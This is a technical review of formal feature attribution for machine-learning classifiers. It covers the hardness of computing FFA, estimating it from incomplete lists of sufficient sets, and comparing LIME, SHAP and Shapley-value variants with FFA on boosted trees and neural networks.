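Counting the minimal vertex covers of a graph is #P-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in #P, the class of problems that involve counting solutions, such as the number of ways to make a logical formula true. Researchers usually regard #P-hardness as stronger evidence against a fast method than NP-hardness.

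The proof shows that anyone who could compute FFA quickly could also count minimal vertex covers quickly. Yu and colleagues do this by connecting one chosen point of the graph to every point of a second copy. Their count misses some covers. For example, if the graph is three points in a row and the chosen point is at one end, their formula gives two minimal covers that contain this point, but there are four.

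The theorem is still true, because a simpler construction works. It starts with a graph that has M minimal vertex covers, adds a new point u, and connects u to every other point.

1. If a minimal cover contains u, the lines from u need nothing else. The rest of the cover must be a minimal cover of the original graph, so there are M covers of this kind.
2. If a minimal cover does not contain u, it must contain the other end of every line from u, which means all the original points. There is exactly one such cover.

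The FFA of u is therefore M/(M + 1). If it is 3/4, then M is 3, as in the loan example. So a fast method for computing FFA would give us M after a single calculation.

### Estimating the scores from part of the list

If we can't compute the complete list, we can stop the loop that lists both kinds of set before it finishes and compute the shares from the minimal sufficient sets found so far. The loop can search for either kind, and it collects the other kind whenever a candidate fails.

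Yu and colleagues recommend searching for contrastive explanations, even though FFA depends only on the sufficient sets. Most early candidates for contrastive explanations fail, so the loop quickly collects many varied sufficient sets. If the loop searches for sufficient sets instead, the solver that proposes candidates tends to change its last proposal only slightly, and many of the sets are similar.

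They tested this on boosted trees that classify images of 10 × 10 pixels, for which they could also compute the exact FFA. There were 15 images for each task. The error below is the sum of the differences from the exact FFA over all 100 pixels:

| Task | After 10 s | After 1 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 or 3 | 5.74 | 4.97 | 3.37 | 2.67 |
| Digits, 1 or 7 | 4.16 | 2.94 | 1.42 | 1.01 |
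| Chest X-rays, pneumonia or normal | 5.37 | 3.78 | 2.22 | 1.64 |

An error of 5.74 means a pixel's score was off by about 0.06 on average. After the first ten seconds, the error fell slowly. For the digits 1 and 3, it took 20 minutes to halve.

### Starting with one kind of set and switching to the other

Aiming at contrastive explanations can take much longer to finish, so Yu, Farr and colleagues start with them and switch to sufficient sets once the early advantage is likely to be over. To switch, the solver only has to prefer candidates with as many free features as possible instead of as few, and it keeps everything it has learned.

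The method looks at the sizes of the 50 most recent sets of each kind and switches as soon as one of these conditions holds:

- average size of the last 50 sufficient sets ÷ average size of the last 50 contrastive explanations ≥ α, with α = 2,
- |size of the newest contrastive explanation − average size of the last 50| ≤ ε, with ε = 1.

The 2023 text swaps the names α and ε when it gives their values, and the version published in 2024 corrects this.

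The size ratio relates to how much work each step takes. When a small candidate fails, almost all the other features remain, and the program has to try dropping them one by one to get a minimal sufficient set. Aiming at sufficient sets avoids this because the program only has to shrink the small set of features outside a large candidate. The other condition, that the contrastive explanations have settled at a similar size, is a rough sign that the sufficient sets they have to hit are varied enough for a good estimate. Yu and colleagues use both conditions because they found examples where each one worked badly alone.

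They compared the three strategies on 75 predictions by boosted trees, 15 from each of five datasets. The images again had 10 × 10 pixels. The figures are averages per prediction, and the times are for finding the exact FFA:

| Dataset | Minimal sufficient sets | Contrastive explanations | Aiming at sufficient sets | Aiming at contrastive explanations | With the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
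| Digits, 1 or 3 | 15,781 | 17,158 | 9,351 s | 14,787 s | 9,971 s |
| Digits, 1 or 7 | 4,028 | 3,559 | 2,844 s | 7,412 s | 2,959 s |
| Chest X-rays | 8,803 | 6,149 | 1,972 s | 8,344 s | 2,016 s |
| Headlines, sarcastic or not | 12,542 | 488 | 670 s | 33,391 s | 975 s |
| Tweets, real disaster or not | 22,853 | 4,792 | 1,439 s | 32,625 s | 1,626 s |
| All | 12,801 | 6,429 | 3,255 s | 19,312 s | 3,510 s |

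Aiming at contrastive explanations took about six times as long on average as aiming at the other kind, and about 50 times as long for the headlines. The number of rounds cannot explain this, because the loop ends only when both lists are complete, whichever kind it aims at. The likely reason is that a successful candidate needs one check, while a set derived from a failed candidate needs many. For the headlines, the program shrank 12,542 sets when aiming at contrastive explanations and only 488 when aiming at the other kind.

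The switch came after 107 seconds on average. It made the whole run about 8% slower than one that aimed at sufficient sets from the start, but the early estimates were better. Without the switch, aiming at contrastive explanations gave the smaller average error only for roughly the first 2% of the slowest strategy's running time.

This early advantage did not appear on the headlines, where aiming at sufficient sets ranked the features better from the beginning. When Yu and colleagues compared the distribution of the scores instead of the ranking, contrastive explanations had an early lead only on the two datasets of digits. The case for starting with contrastive explanations is therefore strongest for digits and may not carry over to other data.

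None of the 75 predictions came from a neural network. They had an average of about 19,000 sets each, counting both kinds. Izza and Marques-Silva measured 71 seconds per set on a fully connected digit network, and at that rate, listing 19,000 sets would take about 16 days. For such networks, FFA will usually have to be computed from a partial list.

### Why an estimate has no error bar

A list of 100 minimal sufficient sets from the loop gives an estimate of a feature's FFA but no confidence interval, because the loop does not draw sets at random. Which sets it finds first depends on the solver, the order in which it drops features, and the sets it already has. If the 100 sets were drawn at random and half of them contained the feature, we could say with 95% confidence that its FFA lies between about 0.4 and 0.6.

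An estimate based on only some of the sets can be far off. Under the rule that requires at least one feature from each of ten pairs, every feature has an FFA of 1/2. But if the first 128 sets found differ only in the last seven pairs, one feature in each of the first three pairs appears necessary and the other irrelevant. Targeting contrastive explanations helps because it steers the loop away from features that all the known sets share.

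Variety can also distort the estimate. Suppose a rule gives class 1 if feature 1 is on, or if feature 2 is on together with at least one feature from each of ten pairs. With all 22 features on, there are 1,025 minimal sufficient sets. One is {1}, and the other 1,024 all contain feature 2. The FFA of feature 1 is about 0.001 and that of feature 2 about 0.999. If the loop aims at contrastive explanations, it may start with a set that contains feature 2 and then try the candidate {2}. This candidate fails, and the loop finds {1}, the only minimal sufficient set without feature 2. After two rounds, both features have an estimated FFA of 1/2. Finding {1} this early helps someone who wants to see the alternatives, but it makes the early FFA estimates wrong.

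We can learn some things about a feature's FFA from an incomplete list. If the feature is in any minimal sufficient set, its FFA is above 0, and if changing the feature alone can change the prediction, its FFA is 1. Otherwise, even 100 sets that all contain the feature are weak evidence of its FFA if we don't know how many sets are missing.

A longer run does not fully solve the problem. Yu and colleagues could not compute the exact FFA for images of 28 × 28 pixels, so they compared earlier estimates with the one they had after two hours. For the digits 1 and 3, the error relative to the two-hour estimate fell from 9.44 after ten seconds to 2.69 after an hour. The estimates were settling down, but the two-hour list may still have been missing a large part of the sets. Yu and colleagues report fast convergence in their experiments and leave open whether it happens in general. Cuartas Granada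 and colleagues call FFA an "unbiased" measure of each feature's influence, but they define it over the complete list, so the word does not apply to estimates from a partial list.

The Shapley values over sufficient sets are easier to estimate with a known accuracy. We can put the features in a random order, fix them one at a time, and give a point to the feature that makes the fixed set sufficient. A feature's score is estimated by its average points over many orders, and because the orders are random, standard statistics can bound the error. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* uses a sampling algorithm of this kind with proven guarantees. But for complex models, its program checks sufficiency only against a finite sample of inputs, so the guarantee covers errors from sampling the orders but not errors from untested inputs.

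## What ordinary attributions were found to leave out

With a complete list of minimal sufficient sets, we can check what an attribution misses. Take the k features with the highest scores and count three things:

- relevant features that are not in the top k,
- minimal sufficient sets that do not fit inside the top k,
- irrelevant features that have a score other than zero.

For the one-neuron network at (1,1,1,1), occlusion gives feature 1 a score of 1 and every other feature 0. Features 1, 2 and 3 are relevant, so occlusion misses two of the three. It also misses both minimal sufficient sets, {1,2} and {1,3}, because feature 1 alone is not sufficient. LIME with a cap of two features keeps feature 1 and either 2 or 3, so it misses one relevant feature and one set. The Shapley values rank features 1, 2 and 3 highest, so with k = 3 no relevant features or sets are missed, but the values don't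 show that features 2 and 3 can replace each other.

The counts depend on k. In the rules with ten pairs, all 20 features are relevant, so a list of the top five always leaves out 15 of them, however good the scores are. If the list of sets is incomplete, the first two counts are lower bounds, and we can't compute the third because we don't know which features are irrelevant.

### LIME and SHAP on boosted trees

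In 2023, Yu and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP with FFA, which scores a feature by the share of minimal sufficient sets that contain it. One of their examples is a model made of three small decision trees, trained on a simplified version of the Adult income data. The input is a separated man with a bachelor's degree who works in sales for at most 40 hours a week, and the model predicts an income below $50,000. There are two minimal sufficient sets, {education, hours} and {education, marital status}, so education has an FFA of 1, while hours and marital status each have 1/2. LIME and SHAP both underrate education and give weight to the man's household role, which is in neither set.

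The weight on household role may not be a mistake, because a feature can affect a model's score without affecting the class. Suppose we give the ignored feature 4 of the one-neuron network a weight of 0.3. The other features add up to a whole number, so the extra 0.3 can raise a sum of 2 to 2.3 but never past the threshold of 2.5, and the network makes the same decision on all sixteen inputs. Feature 4 is still irrelevant to the class, but its Shapley value for the sum rises from 0 to 0.3. That value is correct for the sum and would mislead only someone who took it as a reason for the class.

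The example also shows how sensitive FFA can be to small changes. With education and hours fixed, the trees' sum can still rise to −0.0010, so {education, hours} is only just sufficient. If the sum were 0.002 higher in that worst case, the set would no longer be on the list and the FFA scores could change sharply, while LIME's and SHAP's would hardly change.

Yu and colleagues then trained boosted trees on 11 tabular datasets, with 25 trees per class and three levels in each, and computed the exact FFA for every test input. They took the absolute values of LIME's and SHAP's scores and rescaled them to between 0 and 1. The error is again the sum of the differences from FFA. The rank correlation is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

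| Dataset | LIME: error | SHAP: error | LIME: rank correlation | SHAP: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4.48 | 4.47 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Appendicitis | 2.25 | 2.01 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Australian | 5.13 | 4.49 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Cars | 1.53 | 1.40 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Compas | 3.28 | 2.67 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Heart | 4.48 | 3.71 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Hungarian | 4.56 | 4.14 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Lending | 1.39 | 1.44 | −0.36 | −0.39 |
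| Liver disorder | 2.39 | 2.28 | −0.22 | −0.21 |
| Pima | 2.72 | 3.00 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Recidivism | 4.73 | 4.76 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

On these models, the LIME and SHAP feature rankings were almost no help in predicting how often each feature appears in the minimal sufficient sets. The rank correlation with that frequency, averaged over the 11 datasets, is 0.00 for LIME and 0.02 for SHAP.

### How fair is the comparison?

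The errors are hard to interpret because the scores are on different scales. In the one-neuron network, the Shapley values 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0 rank the features in the same order as the FFA scores 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0, but the error is 1. Dividing the Shapley values by the largest of them reduces the error to 1/2. A list of zeros has an error equal to the average size of a minimal sufficient set, because the FFA scores add up to that size. In the 2020 experiment by Ignatiev and colleagues, this average was 5.3 features on Adult and 6.4 on Recidivism. That experiment used larger boosted trees, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that LIME and SHAP had only slightly smaller errors than a list of zeros would have.

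The rank correlations avoid this problem. But FFA gives many features the same score, and these ties can keep the correlation below 1. In the Adult example with six features, a ranking that orders every pair of features with different FFA scores the same way FFA does has a correlation of only 0.86 under a common way of handling ties. This drop from 1 is small compared with the drop to correlations near zero.

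Taking absolute values may matter more. At the input (1,1,0,1), the one-neuron network still predicts class 1, and the only minimal sufficient set is {1,2}. Feature 3 is off, which counts against class 1. If we compare each feature with an average value of 1/2, the Shapley values for the sum are 1, 1/2, −1/2 and 0. Without the signs, the irrelevant feature 3 gets the same score as the necessary feature 2. A fairer test would have treated scores that count against the prediction as zero.

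This may also help explain why LIME and SHAP agreed poorly with the exact FFA on simpler models. Yu and colleagues used logistic regression to predict whether a code change would introduce a defect, with 500 changes from each of two large software projects, OpenStack and Qt. Logistic regression computes its score by adding up weighted features, so LIME's linear fit should not be a serious obstacle. Yet the rank correlations with the exact FFA were 0.05 and −0.08 for LIME and 0.00 and −0.13 for SHAP. For a linear score, a feature's SHAP value depends on how far its value is from the average, whereas the sufficient sets depend on how far it is from the worst permitted value. These can rank features very differently even when both are computed perfectly.

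On the boosted trees for 10 × 10 images, which Yu and colleagues also used to test their FFA estimates, SHAP did better. The table sets both methods beside those estimates:

| Task | Measure | LIME | SHAP | FFA estimate, 10 s | FFA estimate, 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 or 3 | Error | 11.50 | 10.07 | 5.74 | 2.67 |
| | Rank correlation | −0.15 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Digits, 1 or 7 | Error | 12.64 | 8.28 | 4.16 | 1.01 |
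| | Rank correlation | −0.33 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Chest X-rays | Error | 17.32 | 17.90 | 5.37 | 1.64 |
| | Rank correlation | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

For the digits 1 and 3, SHAP's error is almost twice that of the ten-second estimate, but the two rank the pixels about equally well, and SHAP took less than a second. Enumeration is clearly better only for the X-rays or after a longer run.

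On full-size images (28 × 28 pixels), SHAP's rank correlation with the two-hour FFA estimates was between 0.24 and 0.42, and LIME's was between −0.66 and −0.80. Random scores would give a correlation of about 0, so LIME's nearly reversed ranking must have a systematic cause, perhaps the treatment of pixels with equal scores.

We can also test whether the top features together guarantee the prediction. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) applies this test to Anchors, a method that returns a set of features instead of scores. On boosted trees, the set failed to guarantee the prediction in 80.5% of cases on Adult, 84.4% on Compas and over 99% on Recidivism and German credit, but only 3% on Lending. Results were similar for LIME and SHAP when their outputs were read as sets. The test allowed every combination of feature values, and failure rates were lower when inputs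 had to follow rules extracted from the data.

Yu and colleagues' comparisons all used boosted trees or logistic regression, so we can't assume that the same numbers hold for neural networks.

### How many top pixels are in small contrastive explanations?

Every feature in a contrastive explanation is relevant to the prediction, so even an incomplete list of these explanations can reveal relevant features that an attribution leaves out. In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues applied this to boosted trees that distinguish real handwritten digits from fakes drawn by a neural network. For each of 100 images, they listed the 100 smallest contrastive explanations, which together contained about 60 of the 784 pixels. They compared these with the same number of pixels with the highest absolute SHAP scores and found that, on average, 40% of the SHAP pixels were also in the contrastive explanations.

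A random choice of 60 pixels would have given an overlap of about 8%, so Ignatiev and colleagues describe the result as a significant correlation. The result also means that SHAP's top 60 left out about 36 provably relevant pixels per image. Some of these omissions may be unavoidable, because an image may have far more than 60 relevant pixels. The roughly 36 pixels that only SHAP selected may also be relevant, since they may belong to larger contrastive explanations that Ignatiev and colleagues did not list.

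For one real image of a six, the contrastive explanations also showed why SHAP had given certain pixels high scores. Many bright pixels at the edge of the image were contrastive explanations on their own, so changing any one of them was enough to turn "real" into "fake". The fakes sometimes have a few grey pixels at the edge, and the trees had learned to use these to identify fakes. Pixels in the middle changed the prediction only when changed in pairs. SHAP marked both groups as important but did not show this difference.

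### Changing only the top features

Another way to test an attribution is to search for altered inputs while allowing only certain features to change. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, did this with DiCE, the program that searches for several different altered inputs at once, and with the method of Wachter and colleagues. They defined two measures for a feature that LIME or SHAP ranks highly:

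necessity = share of the requested altered inputs found when only this feature may change

sufficiency = share found when all features may change − share found when this feature stays fixed

If the search is perfect and we request only one altered input, a feature has a necessity of 1 exactly when it is a contrastive explanation on its own, which makes it necessary in the sense used so far. Requesting more inputs makes the measure too strict. A binary feature has only one other value, so if we request eight different altered inputs, the search can find at most one, and the feature's necessity can't exceed 1/8.

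They tested classifiers on three tabular datasets, with 200 inputs each. On German credit data, which has 20 features, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing only the 17 features outside the top three changed the prediction almost every time. Changing 17 features would be expected to work more often than changing one. But if the prediction can change while the top three stay fixed, the top three are not sufficient. So for almost every applicant, no minimal sufficient set fitted inside LIME's or SHAP's top three, which left out at least one relevant feature. Each altered input is a counterexample to sufficiency, so no verifier is needed to establish this.

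The sufficiency of single features was also close to 0 on German credit and Adult. This is weak evidence against the attributions, because a high attribution score doesn't mean that a feature guarantees the prediction by itself. In the one-neuron network, for example, every feature has a sufficiency of 0 on this measure, including feature 1, which is in both minimal sufficient sets.

On the LendingClub loan dataset, LIME ranked the lender's own grade for each loan as the most important feature for 98% of the inputs, and SHAP did so for 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce one altered input that received a different prediction.

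Mothilal and colleagues also tested a neural network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, which predicted from 222 features whether an emergency patient would be admitted to hospital. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature altered the prediction almost twice as often as changing its first or second. For about a quarter of the patients, that third feature was the nurse's rating of how urgent the case was. With any one of the top three features fixed, DiCE could still change every prediction, so none of those features was sufficient alone. DiCE also found altered inputs in which changes to demographic details helped change the prediction. LIME's scores had made the model look fair because they gave more weight to patients' complaints than to details such as race and gender.

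Mothilal and colleagues also scored each feature by how often it changed in the altered inputs. On German credit data, the features LIME ranked 13th and 18th were the two that changed most often for 98% of the inputs. This doesn't prove that LIME overlooked the two most important features, because DiCE deliberately varies its answers, which spreads the changes over more features, and some of the changes may be unnecessary. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) combines DiCE with similar measures on data for assessing oil and gas prospects, and also finds cases where LIME's or SHAP's ranking of features differs from the ranking by necessity or sufficiency.

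### Highlighted regions in two image networks

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) tests attributions directly on two neural networks, both with the ResNet18 architecture. One detects bleeding in brain scans and the other detects smiles in photographs. The researchers computed scores with four methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP that uses gradients. They kept the pixels above a cut-off and made two checks:

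- Does the output stay close to the original when other values replace all the remaining pixels?
- Does the output fall to its average level when other values replace the highlighted pixels?

On 20 scans and 100 faces, many methods found regions that passed the first check, at least at some cut-offs, so the highlighted pixels were often enough to keep the output. None of the four reliably found regions that passed the second check, because the rest of the image still supported the prediction without those pixels. We would expect this pattern if an attribution shows one sufficient region and leaves out another.

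The researchers also searched directly for small regions that passed each check. In the brain scans they show, the regions that preserved the output covered one or two of the bleeds but never all of them. The regions whose removal lowered the output to its average covered at least part of every bleed. We would expect this from the duality if each bleed alone is enough for the prediction, because changing the prediction would then require removing all of them.

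The checks are weaker than the definitions of sufficient and prediction-changing sets because they average the network's output over replacement values, so the prediction may still change for particular values. In one scan, removing all the bleeds lowered the output to about 0.64, which was also the network's output for the average image. If the network reports bleeding at any output above 0.5, the predicted class did not change.

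The result for smiles has another weakness. When the researchers removed only the smile region and had a generative model fill the gap, the new faces also smiled, and the network still predicted a smile. They conclude that the rest of the face contains important features. But the generative model may have inferred the smile from the cheeks and eyes and then drawn a new mouth for the network to recognise, so the test doesn't show whether the network itself uses the cheeks and eyes.

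### Can exact Shapley values mislead?

The comparisons so far combine two possible faults. SHAP may estimate the Shapley values badly, or the exact values may be the wrong thing to look at. *Verified SHAP* (2026) uses bound propagation to calculate provable limits on the exact Shapley values of neural networks, and researchers can check for the first fault by testing SHAP's estimates against these limits. Huang and Marques-Silva argued in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that the second fault is real because even exact values can give an irrelevant feature some importance and a relevant feature none.

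Marques-Silva's *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* gives a small example that uses a hand-written rule rather than a trained network. The rule takes four binary features and outputs class 1 if x₄ is on and exactly two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are on. At (1,1,1,1), all three are on, so the class is 0. The contrastive explanations are {1}, {2} and {3}, and the only minimal sufficient set is {1,2,3}. Feature 4 is irrelevant because, when the other three are on, the class is 0 whatever the value of x₄.

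To get the Shapley values, let the features without their actual values be on or off with equal probability, and average the output. Feature 4 is equally likely to arrive first, second, third or last:

| When feature 4 arrives | Average output before | Average output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| second | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| third | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| last | 0 | 0 | 0 |

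The average change, which is feature 4's Shapley value, is 11/64, or about 0.17. The Shapley values of all four features must add up to the actual output minus the overall average, 0 − 3/16, so features 1, 2 and 3 get about −0.12 each. Feature 4 therefore has the largest value in absolute terms, even though it is irrelevant. It also has the largest value with a baseline of 0, where it gets 1/4 and the others get −1/12 each.

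In this example, feature 4 has a positive value because switching it on makes class 1 more likely, while the other three features have negative values and push the output towards the actual class, 0. A reader would mistake feature 4 for the main reason for the prediction only by ignoring the signs.

The signs of the Shapley values don't help in the other example from the same paper. At its input (0,0,1,1), the minimal sufficient sets are {1,2} and {2,4}, so feature 2 is necessary and features 1 and 4 can replace each other, much as in the one-neuron network. But feature 4 has a Shapley value of exactly 0, because adding it raises the average output in some orders and lowers it in others, and the effects cancel out. The irrelevant feature 3 has a value of about 0.08. Someone using these values to look for alternatives would miss the set {2,4}.

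*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge the possible objections that other definitions of Shapley values exist and that their examples are simple classifiers. By 2026, they and Olivier Létoffé had also found similar examples in models with continuous outputs, as *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* describes. One of the simplest is a regression tree with two binary features that outputs 1 when x₁ is 1, and otherwise −1/2 or 3/2 depending on x₂. At (1,1), x₁ alone guarantees the output, but its Shapley value is 0 and that of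 x₂ is 1/4.

These examples prove that misleading rankings can occur, but they don't establish how common such rankings are. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the distribution of such functions to later research. The critics nevertheless said in 2026 that the most significant conclusions in the many publications that build on SHAP should be reassessed. That seems too broad. The criticism applies to papers that used SHAP to identify which features secured a particular prediction, but much less to papers that used it to describe average contributions to a model's output.

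The main disagreement is about what "no influence" means. Shapley's rule gives zero to a feature that never changes the output in any combination. In the rule with "exactly two", feature 4 does change the output for many other inputs, so its value of 0.17 is consistent with Shapley's conditions. The critics want a score of zero for any feature that is irrelevant to this one prediction. Both demands are reasonable, but for different questions. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two attribution methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which conditions one prefers. Using FFA is also a choice, which Yu and colleagues accept when they make their conclusion depend on whether "we agree that FFA is a correct measure". There is good reason to choose FFA to find which sets of features guarantee a decision, but not to find how much each feature raised a predicted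 price.

### The corrected Shapley values

The corrected scores that Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva propose are the Shapley values over sufficient sets. For the rule with "exactly two", features 1, 2 and 3 get 1/3 each and feature 4 gets 0. They show that these scores have three properties that SHAP's lack:

- A feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant.
- Renaming or renumbering the classes does not change the scores.
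- The classes do not have to be numbers.

For the one-neuron network at (1,1,1,1), the corrected scores equal the ordinary Shapley values with a baseline of 0. They match because 0 is the least favorable value of every feature for class 1, so if fixing a set of features keeps the prediction at class 1 when the others are 0, it does so for any values of the others. Ordinary Shapley values can go wrong when no single baseline is the worst case.

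The researchers' program for estimating these scores, nuSHAP, let them include a neural network in a comparison with SHAP. Both methods used the same sampled inputs to keep the comparison fair. The researchers compared the top five features using rank-biased overlap, which ranges from 0 for lists with no feature in common to 1 for identical lists and gives the first few places the most weight. The average overlap was 0.84 for a small decision tree on iris flowers and between 0.05 and 0.17 for boosted trees on three datasets. For a convolutional neural network on 20 images of handwritten digits, the average was 0.0 and the highest value for any image was 0.06.

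This is the neural network result closest to a comparison with sufficient sets, but it doesn't show which score was wrong. With 784 pixels, two methods can highlight the same stroke of a digit but share none of their five chosen pixels, so their overlap is zero, as if they disagreed completely. Some of nuSHAP's sets might also fail for inputs outside its sample.

### Theorems about what attributions can't do

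Attribution methods often disagree with one another, so they can't all agree with the sufficient sets. Sarpong and Commey describe a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which they summarise as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) summarise it more specifically as showing that "completeness and linearity cannot coexist". Taken literally, this can't be right, because Shapley values are both complete (they add up to the change in output) and linear (the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of the two models' scores).

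Caraker and colleagues' own theorem concerns what happens when we train a model again. They consider three properties of a feature ranking:

- faithful: the ranking follows the importance of the features in the model,
- stable: it stays the same when we retrain the model with a different random seed,
- complete: it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

When features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, a ranking provably cannot be faithful to the model, stable across training runs and free of ties all at once. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run an equally good model that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking has to change between the two models, so it is not stable. A ranking that stays the same is either wrong about one of the models or leaves the two features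 tied.

In one example, a lender's model uses both annual income and the ratio of debt to income. Over 20 training runs, SHAP can rank income as the main factor about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They stress that they are not criticizing SHAP, which correctly describes each model. They recommend averaging the SHAP scores of at least 25 models, which they say brings the share of reversed rankings below 1% but leaves interchangeable features tied.

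This instability differs from having alternatives inside one model, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose features 2 and 3 always have the same value in the training data. One network may learn to output class 1 when features 1 and 2 are on, and another when features 1 and 3 are on. Both fit the data equally well. If all inputs are permitted, the only minimal sufficient set at (1,1,1,1) is {1,2} for the first network and {1,3} for the second. Features 2 and 3 are not interchangeable in either network, and you can't learn what the second network does by listing the first one's sufficient sets.

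With a baseline of 0, the average Shapley values of these two networks are 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0. They rank the features in the same order as the values for the one-neuron network (2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0), which, unlike these two, accepts either of the two tied features. So when an averaged attribution gives two features equal scores, we still have to list the sets for each network to tell whether any network treats the two features as substitutes.
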